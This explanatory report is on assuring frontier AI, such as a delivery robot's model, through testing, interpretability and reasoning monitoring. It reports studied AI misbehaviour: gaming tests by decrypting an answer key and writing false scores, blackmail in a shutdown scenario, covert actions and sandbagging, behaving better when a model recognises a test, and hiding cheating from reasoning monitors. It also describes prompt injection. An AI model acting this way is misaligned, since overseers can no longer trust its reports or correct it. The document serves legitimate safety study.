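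Attacks through a foundation model's input have some precedents. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with specially designed stickers, and attackers have typed database commands into web forms. But a sticker could only change which of a fixed set of answers the classifier gave. Programmers found a strict solution for web forms, which is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally strict solution for a model that has to interpret both the command and the text.

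The possible damage depends on what the scaffold allows the model to do. If the model can only choose between three approved routes, a misleading notice can at worst make it take the wrong one. If it can also unlock the parcel compartment, the company could lose its parcels because of such a notice.

Separate standards cover the safety and security of road vehicles. ISO 21448, a safety standard, excludes deliberate attacks, so the SMIRK team gave security a low priority. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the use of one Chinese word for both safety and security, gives an example of why the two analyses have to be considered together. Engineers claim in a safety case that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception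 system. The safety claim no longer holds, but a reviewer who checks only whether the hazard analysis was thorough may never ask about the update.

A delivery robot that uses a frontier model may do the same wrong thing whether it reads a malicious notice or an old notice meant for another courier. ISO 21448 excludes the first case because it is an attack, but should cover the second because it is an ordinary misunderstanding. Since the resulting behaviour can be the same, it makes little sense to analyse the two cases separately.

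### Which premises of a classical safety case fail?

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments, and compared the needs of current AI with practice in fields like aviation, rail and nuclear power. They write that a classical safety case depends on engineers building the system to a precise specification, understanding how its components behave and being able to identify its hazards systematically. It also depends on the same input giving the same output, and on the design staying fixed after certification until somebody deliberately changes it.

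They argue that generative and frontier AI undermines nearly all of these premises. Developers discover abilities after training, evaluate some behaviour without an agreed right answer, and may depend on a supplier's updates. Behaviour also depends heavily on prompts, tools and retrieved documents. Regulators often use compute or capability thresholds as a substitute for acceptable safety, and different thresholds can lead to conflicting conclusions.

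The comparison makes classical practice look tidier than it was, as Lee and colleagues partly concede. They accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators, incomplete information and systems that drift over time. In their view, AI differs because "the locus and timing of uncertainty is shifted": during evaluation and use, engineers learn important facts about the system that they would once have settled during design.

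SMIRK helps show which of these disruptions began with frontier models. Two of the premises already failed for SMIRK, since nobody could write a complete specification of a pedestrian or explain how 7.5 million weights recognised one. But its version stayed fixed, and its hazards were few enough to list.

A frontier model that runs on the robot itself at temperature 0 produces largely repeatable output, though it may make the same mistake every time. Repeatability therefore distinguishes frontier models from earlier AI components less than it seems to.

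The claim about discovering capabilities after training is stronger. If engineers don't know what a component can do when they write its safety case, they can't be sure their hazard analysis covers its capabilities. Lee and colleagues recommend that claims state their conditions explicitly and that developers renew the evidence as the system changes. That seems right, but those conditions are hard to specify for a robot that reads free text.

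### Different in kind or in degree?

Dependability engineers, who work on computer systems whose failure could be disastrous, have good reason to doubt that frontier models are "qualitatively" different from earlier AI, as people often describe them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the principles of classical assurance, under which passing tests is not enough. Engineers must also know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that keep people safe. That knowledge is missing for frontier models, as it was for the neural networks in older self-driving cars.

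Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 paper places AI systems on a continuum, from cars in which AI handles perception and conventional engineering does much of the rest to general-purpose agents. Between them are systems designed for a specific purpose, such as logistics, and then systems that consist mostly of AI with a thin layer of other software around it. Across this range, Bloomfield and Rushby give the same basic advice: treat the AI as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its work. They consider it a mistake to concentrate on making the model trustworthy.

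On this view, frontier models make an old problem bigger but don't change its solution. The argument is persuasive about opacity, because nobody understood the weights of earlier, smaller networks either.

But an external checker needs something to check against. SMIRK's anomaly detector could compare an object with the training data, and its rule engine could apply simple physics. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for general-purpose agents. They expect many checkers to need AI too, which helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. So even on a continuum, the recommended checkers eventually have much less to check against.

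The differences can be sorted by how they affect the assurance routine. A difference is one of degree if a step still applies but takes more work or gives weaker results, and one of kind if the step has nothing left to work on.

| Feature | SMIRK's detector | Frontier model driving the robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque weights | About 7.5 million | Up to trillions | Not new |
| Errors outside the training data | Trouble with a construction worker | Trouble with unfamiliar places and requests | Not new |
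| Incomplete specification | Labels define "pedestrian" | Many decisions have no agreed labels | Degree |
| Inputs and outputs | Images in, boxes out | Images and free text in, long sequences of actions out | Degree |
| Unknown training data | None, since the team made it all | Most of it, for a buyer | Degree |
| Dependence on surrounding software | Cropping and thresholds | Prompts, tools and memory | Degree |
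| Set of abilities | Fixed by the design | Partly discovered after training | Kind |
| Source of instructions | The engineers' code | Potentially any text the model reads | Kind |

Unknown training data counts as a difference of degree because the problem predates frontier models. The SMIRK team trained its detector from scratch, but many developers of narrow components started from a network someone else had trained on general photographs.

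The two differences of kind are open to challenge, because game-playing agents found strategies that surprised their developers long before frontier models existed. But those agents were still playing the game their developers had chosen, and the engineers could list every move available to them. By contrast, a model with a terminal, a web browser and an email account can start a task that is not in any hazard analysis.

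Both differences also depend on how a company uses the model. Suppose the delivery robot's frontier model may only report pedestrians' positions, in a fixed format, to a separate planner, so it can't act on its other abilities. A misleading sign could still make it report a person who isn't there or miss one who is, and either error could be fatal. These are the same two hazards the SMIRK team started with, and engineers can set limits for them and count the failures. "Qualitatively different" is therefore a fair description of a frontier model that reads free text and chooses its own actions, but it is mostly wrong when the same model only detects pedestrians.

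## How much can testing show?

A clean test record puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, and the limit depends mainly on the number of tests. Suppose the delivery robot has a probability p of a serious failure on any one delivery. The chance of n deliveries in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

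(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 deliveries without a failure, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails on fewer than 1 per cent of deliveries. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 deliveries aren't enough to establish that. If one delivery fails, the company needs about 474 deliveries in total to support the same claim.

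### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

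| Claim, with 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 deliveries | 300 deliveries |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a million deliveries | 3 million deliveries |
| Fewer reported injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

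Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has driven almost as far as the first of these figures. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million miles without a driver. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that Waymo matches the human rate.

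Common failures are much easier to measure. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82 per cent reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. An independent study of only about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That is roughly 64 crashes instead of 203, too large a difference to be chance, although the result still depends on choosing a fair comparison group of human drivers.

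Aviation sets a much harder target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure at that rate would take about 10^10 hours of operation, which is more than a million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

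Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Frequent faults appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control program whose estimated average time to the next failure rose as engineers fixed it. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimate at that point, and after 130 it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. Ruling out new faults is even harder for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one mistake can change billions of weights.

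### Four assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, that the chance of failure stays the same, that the trials are independent, and that the testers recognise every failure. All four assumptions are harder to meet with general-purpose models, especially the first two.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They add that nobody knows how to measure how demanding an environment is, so engineers can't use a result from one place to predict reliability in another. A company can sample the speeds and weather its robot will encounter, but customers will change the instructions they write once they learn what the robot understands, so last month's instructions may not represent later ones.

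The system also changes during testing. A strict tester would restart the count after every change to the model, prompt or tools. With 100 robots each making 50 deliveries a day, three million clean deliveries take 600 days, and few companies would leave a frontier model unchanged for that long. Even with frozen weights, the system still changes if the scaffold lets the model keep notes from one day to the next.

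Tests that resemble each other are not independent. If a company writes 100 scenes and generates 100 rewordings of each, it has 10,000 tests but far fewer independent trials, because a model that misunderstands one scene can fail all 100 of its rewordings.

The arithmetic is still useful when its assumptions are false, because a claim is certainly too optimistic if a company has too little evidence for it even under ideal conditions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that the assumptions are normally false. It also objects to judging a car by its mileage alone, since developers take many precautions before the car drives anywhere.

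The alternative is to ask how much testing should change an existing opinion. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a component fails once in a million uses, but see a 10 per cent chance that a design flaw makes it fail once in 10,000. The chance of 30,000 uses without a failure is 97 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. After such a run, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. For the same run, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that the component fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. The extra confidence comes from the engineers' initial 90 per cent, which for a conventional component rests on knowledge of its design. It is hard to say what would justify such a number for a frontier model.

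### A hundred steps in a row

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps right in a row. To finish 99 per cent of such jobs without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time. People who doubt that agents can do long jobs often cite this calculation, but it assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole job fail.

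Agents repair some of their errors. A coding agent that breaks a program can usually detect the error by running the tests. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but corrects 80 per cent of its mistakes, 0.2 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it completes 82 per cent of 100-step jobs. A robot has fewer chances to correct its mistakes, because it can't undo a collision.

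Errors also cluster. Suppose the robot's camera is dirty on one delivery in ten, and the robot gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong on those deliveries and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but it completes all the clean-camera deliveries and almost none of the others, so its success rate is 90 per cent instead of 37. A company can't tell from the average error rate alone which of these robots it has, so there is good reason to measure success on whole jobs, as METR does for its time horizons.

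Retries help less when errors cluster, though. If a robot's errors were independent, a second attempt would often succeed after a first failure, but if a dirty camera caused that failure, the second attempt will probably fail too.

### The same easy questions, sixteen times

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right in one attempt, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models are right every time. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a group only if at least three out of four people had answered its first question correctly.

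Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in all. A single wrong answer can lower this score sharply. If a model answers one question correctly five times out of six, only five of the 15 ways to pick four of its six answers avoid the wrong one, so its score for the group can't exceed one third.

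| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models of the 18 tested were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts but averaged 85.8 per cent when a question counted only if all 16 attempts at it were right. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 attempts right on only 61 per cent of questions, so the errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

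Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet nearly 19 points apart here. A company could not have predicted that gap from general capability. (Refusals to answer harmless questions explain 2.5 points of Fable's shortfall.)

For the top 12 models, in between 61 and 85 per cent of the groups with any failure, the model failed on just one version of the question and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one version of each question would often have missed the problem. Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three together accounted for 11.

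About 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use one of these models to interpret images from a robot's camera. Longer reasoning helped little with vision. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its all-16 score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision.

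These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People made mistakes too. Individuals got 90.8 per cent of the final set's first questions right, which is below the top models' one-attempt scores. Nobody asked the same person the same question four times, so we can't tell from the study whether people are more consistent than the models. The results do show that a single-attempt score can hide large differences in consistency.

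### Measuring how agents fail

*Humanity's First Exam* deliberately leaves out tools and long tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested agents on GAIA, a benchmark that involves web research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made 20 per cent of tool calls fail.

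They defined 12 measures in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changes, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm its failures do. For a task that an agent completes with frequency p, for example, the consistency of its results is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Consistent failure scores as well as consistent success because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability. If two agents both succeed 90 per cent of the time, but one always fails on the same tenth of tasks, its owner can learn not to give it those tasks.

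Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the combined reliability score, which barely improved on the GAIA benchmark and improved moderately on τ-bench. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the request. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate better on average. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed, which a robot would need to do to know when to ask for help.

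The study's newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each benchmark used one scaffold, so the slow progress may not have continued. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the all-16 score rose quickly, from 83.4 to 92.4 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and from 49.7 to 73.7 per cent between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but these scores are for single questions rather than agents' work.

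Other researchers have turned this into advice for test reports. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, some runs or none, and checks whether a change to the agent moves tasks between groups. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers also record how often the agent attempts forbidden actions, how often those attempts are blocked, and how long the agent takes to return to a safe state. It keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum for each before testing begins. Separate measures seem wiser than one combined score, in which good consistency could make up for poor recovery. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their combined score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

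### When the answer key is wrong

All of these figures depend on correct grading. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. A wrong key makes an agent that is correct and confident look overconfident. On the clean tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly, and so did the accuracy of their confidence.

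Kelly and colleagues also found flaws in their own questions. A quality check removed 115 of the 251 question groups that remained after the human trials, for problems such as ambiguous wording, incorrect answers or variants that changed the task.

SWE-bench Verified was long the best-known test of coding agents. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and OpenAI helped select them in 2024 to exclude faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the software tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, and models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises them. The two defects can also combine, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty test that an equally good new solution would fail.

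Training data can distort test results even when no test question has leaked word for word. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. A model that repeats the textbook answer would do better on the original riddle than its reasoning warrants. Kelly and colleagues limit leaks by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private, but testers who run private questions on a hosted model still have to send them to the developer's servers.

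Grading errors matter more as systems improve. A second model checked the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* and judged that the grader might have wrongly failed about 0.3 per cent of all answers. That error rate is tolerable when models fail 3 per cent of the time, but the test could not confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000, because false failures would outnumber real ones by 30 to one. Wrong passes are worse for safety. K2-Horizon's agent passed by downloading a missing file, and checking only its final answer would not have revealed this, because the answer was correct.

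### Showing that a model can't do something

A model that succeeds at a task once has the ability, but if it fails, the tester may have used the wrong prompt, too little reasoning or a poor scaffold. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because developers want to show that the model lacks them.

Settings can greatly affect a model's results. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right all 16 times in 8.0 per cent of groups with its reasoning switched off and 44.7 per cent at high effort. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting and tool use. They estimated that most improved benchmark results by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. A test result from the week of a model's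 release may therefore be out of date once users have worked out how to use the model.

The 3/n rule applies to abilities too. If testers ask a model 300 times to write a working attack on a computer system and it never succeeds, they can conclude that its success rate with that prompt and scaffold is below 1 per cent. But if the rate were 1 per cent, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

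Fine-tuning is a stronger way to look for hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training these models on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully without the password, and sometimes restored other locked abilities too. This is encouraging because a few demonstrations are far too few to teach most of these skills from scratch. But the researchers had built the lock themselves, and a model that learned to hold back in some other way might be harder to unlock. Outside testers also often can't fine-tune proprietary models.

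So testers who claim that a model lacks an ability should state how hard they tried to find it. "It failed with our best scaffold, 1,000 attempts and fine-tuning" is much better evidence than "it scored 4 per cent", but neither result rules out that a better method could later reveal the ability.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen built a simple form of this into its diesel cars, which were programmed to detect the conditions of an emissions test and cut their pollution only then. A frontier model can recognize that a scenario looks like a test without being programmed to, because it was trained on a great deal of text about AI evaluations.

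In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. If one test and one real conversation are picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for a small group of people. Both the models and the people spotted tests more easily when they involved an agent at work than when they were ordinary chats.

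Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put models in more than 180 environments that gave them a chance to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from the user. Training against this behaviour cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model thought it was in a test and more common if it didn't. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the trained model being better at recognising tests.

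Anthropic reported around the same time that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated behaviour test. By February 2026, the problem had kept Apollo Research from completing an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour during its early access, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal verdict without much more work.

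The same model raised its score on a test of ability by recognizing the test. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic found two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, after long and fruitless searches, guessed that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 break-in also seem to have focused mainly on how their evaluation worked.

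Testers could greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it classifies as real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90 per cent of tests. Testers will observe misbehaviour in 1 per cent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong number. Filtering out transcripts in which the model mentions a test helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

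Some test evidence is still useful even though models can recognise tests. Needham and colleagues asked their models directly whether a transcript was a test, and a model that can answer this when asked may not consider it while working. Many of the tests that models recognise are unrealistic, with invented company names and implausibly convenient temptations, and testers can improve them by replaying real tasks. A model may also treat real use as a possible test, in which case it will behave as well as it does in testing. Most importantly, recognising a test doesn't help a model do something it can't do. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* miscounted the mugs even though they may well have recognised that they were taking an exam.

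The damage from test awareness therefore depends on what is being tested. It is a minor concern next to sample size and unrepresentative scenes when the test is whether the delivery robot can find a side door or detect a child behind a parked car. It is a serious flaw in a test of whether the robot's model would hide a mistake from the company or break a rule when it believes nobody will check, because the model's belief about being observed is part of what the testers are trying to vary. Real deliveries give better evidence of such behaviour, since there is no test to recognise, but the company learns about it only after it has happened on a real street.

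## What can be learned by looking inside a model, or by proof?

If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal this, but examining its internal numbers might. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to an answer.

### From neurons to features

The simplest approach is to study one neuron at a time. A neuron is one of the numbers that a feed-forward network computes between its two multiplications. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

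Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got around this by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks using parts that are easier to read. From the vector x that enters a layer, the transcoder computes

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)  and  ŷ = W_dec a

Each number in a is the activity of one "feature", and JumpReLU sets it to zero unless it passes a threshold. The transcoder's output, ŷ, approximates the feed-forward network's output, y. In the full method, each feature also contributes to later layers. Training reduces the error |ŷ − y|² plus a penalty that grows as more features become active. The penalty keeps the number of active features to about a hundred for each token. Otherwise, the transcoder could use all its features at once and be as hard to read as the original network.

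The researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas". Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The method traces how features produce an answer by multiplying each feature's activity by the strength of its connection to a later feature. Suppose "Texas" has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while "say a capital" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to the same feature. "Texas" then contributes 1.2 and "say a capital" contributes 0.6, so "Texas" supplies two thirds of the total. Repeating this for every pair of active features gives an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which for one prompt.

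Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", which it could have worked out or memorised. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently used both the two-step reasoning and the shortcut at the same time.

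The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" became less active, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". These edits show that the features helped cause the answer rather than merely correlating with it.

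The method also works on some questions closer to professional judgement. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the same model reading a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggesting what to ask next. Its graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. After researchers suppressed those features, the model's first suggestion became a question about appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis.

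### How much of the model do these accounts cover?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the graphs for those prompts captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a smaller research model, replacing all the feed-forward networks with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in only half of the test cases, which excluded easy tokens. For a single prompt, the researchers can add correction terms that make the outputs match the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. Ameisen and colleagues also remove about nine tenths of a graph's features to make it readable, which loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.

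The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they can show that information moved from "side" to "door" but not why. They also cover only active features, which is a serious gap when the question is why something didn't happen. In one example, a user hid a forbidden word in the initial letters of other words, and the model began to answer before it refused. The graph showed how the model had spelled out the word but not why the refusal features had stayed inactive. The researchers had to guess the reason by comparing the prompt with a plainer one, then test the guess by activating a feature. An investigator who wants to know why a robot failed to stop would often face the same difficulty.

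In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for popular open-weight models. A delivery company that uses one of these models could try the method on a puzzling decision if someone has trained a transcoder for that model.

### Words the model hasn't written

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents a quicker technique, the Jacobian lens. The researchers made tiny changes to a layer's vector h, mathematically speaking, and calculated the effect on the final vector at that position and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gave one matrix per layer:

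J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a vector of the model's internal activity by J, and then by the matrix that normally produces token scores, gives a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to use at some point. These words may never appear in its output. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

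Some of the words would be useful warnings. While Claude read search results that contained a prompt injection, the list included "injection" and "fake". In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

The lens also gives direct evidence about test awareness. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of a plan to shut it down and had material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's list contained "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did once the researchers had suppressed the patterns for such words. Its clean record in the test was therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't blackmail a real executive. The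 experiment doesn't prove that it would, because suppressing the patterns may have had other effects too.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. The patterns it detects make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Removing them cut performance on multi-step reasoning to almost zero, but Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions.

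Well-practised behaviour can bypass these patterns. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude misidentified the language of a Spanish passage but still continued it in Spanish. If training made skipping a safety check similarly automatic, the lens might show nothing unusual.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on single neurons. Cammarata had helped to find the evidence that originally convinced much of the field of superposition. On a second look, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars seemed to be responding to a V shape they share. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90 per cent of what the essay calls "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent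 had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

If this is right, researchers can study the network itself and avoid the errors a transcoder introduces. But the essay presents itself as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's inner workings.

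The figures of 90 and 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. An engineer could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a choice between two doors. Knowing how they combine matters more for assurance, and so far researchers know this only for selected answers. Interpretability can therefore reveal a fault, but failing to find one is poor evidence that the model has none.

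### Does the written reasoning match?

Many models write out reasoning before they act, which people can read without special tools. If a robot's model writes "this notice is for another courier", a reviewer can check that against the camera image. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much reading the reasoning helps to detect cheating. A second model looked for two known ways of cheating on coding tasks. It caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it had only the agent's actions.

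A model's written reasoning is also output from the model, and it can leave out or misrepresent what led to the answer. Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to work out 5 × cos(23423) and told it that a person had got 4. The model could not do the calculation. It divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and presented this as a step towards the answer. (In radians, the true cosine is about 0.76.) On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps.

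*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often this kind of omission happens. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

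The 2026 experiments with the Jacobian lens help explain how a model can leave so much out of its written reasoning. Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", while the output contained only the sentence. A model can do a short calculation within a single pass through the network, but a longer one has to go through the written text. The text should therefore be more informative about long plans than about quick decisions, such as a robot's choice to swerve left, which may need no written reasoning.

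Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A company that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good.

### Proving something about a network

Formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. To verify a network, engineers specify a set of inputs and a condition on the output. Software then proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

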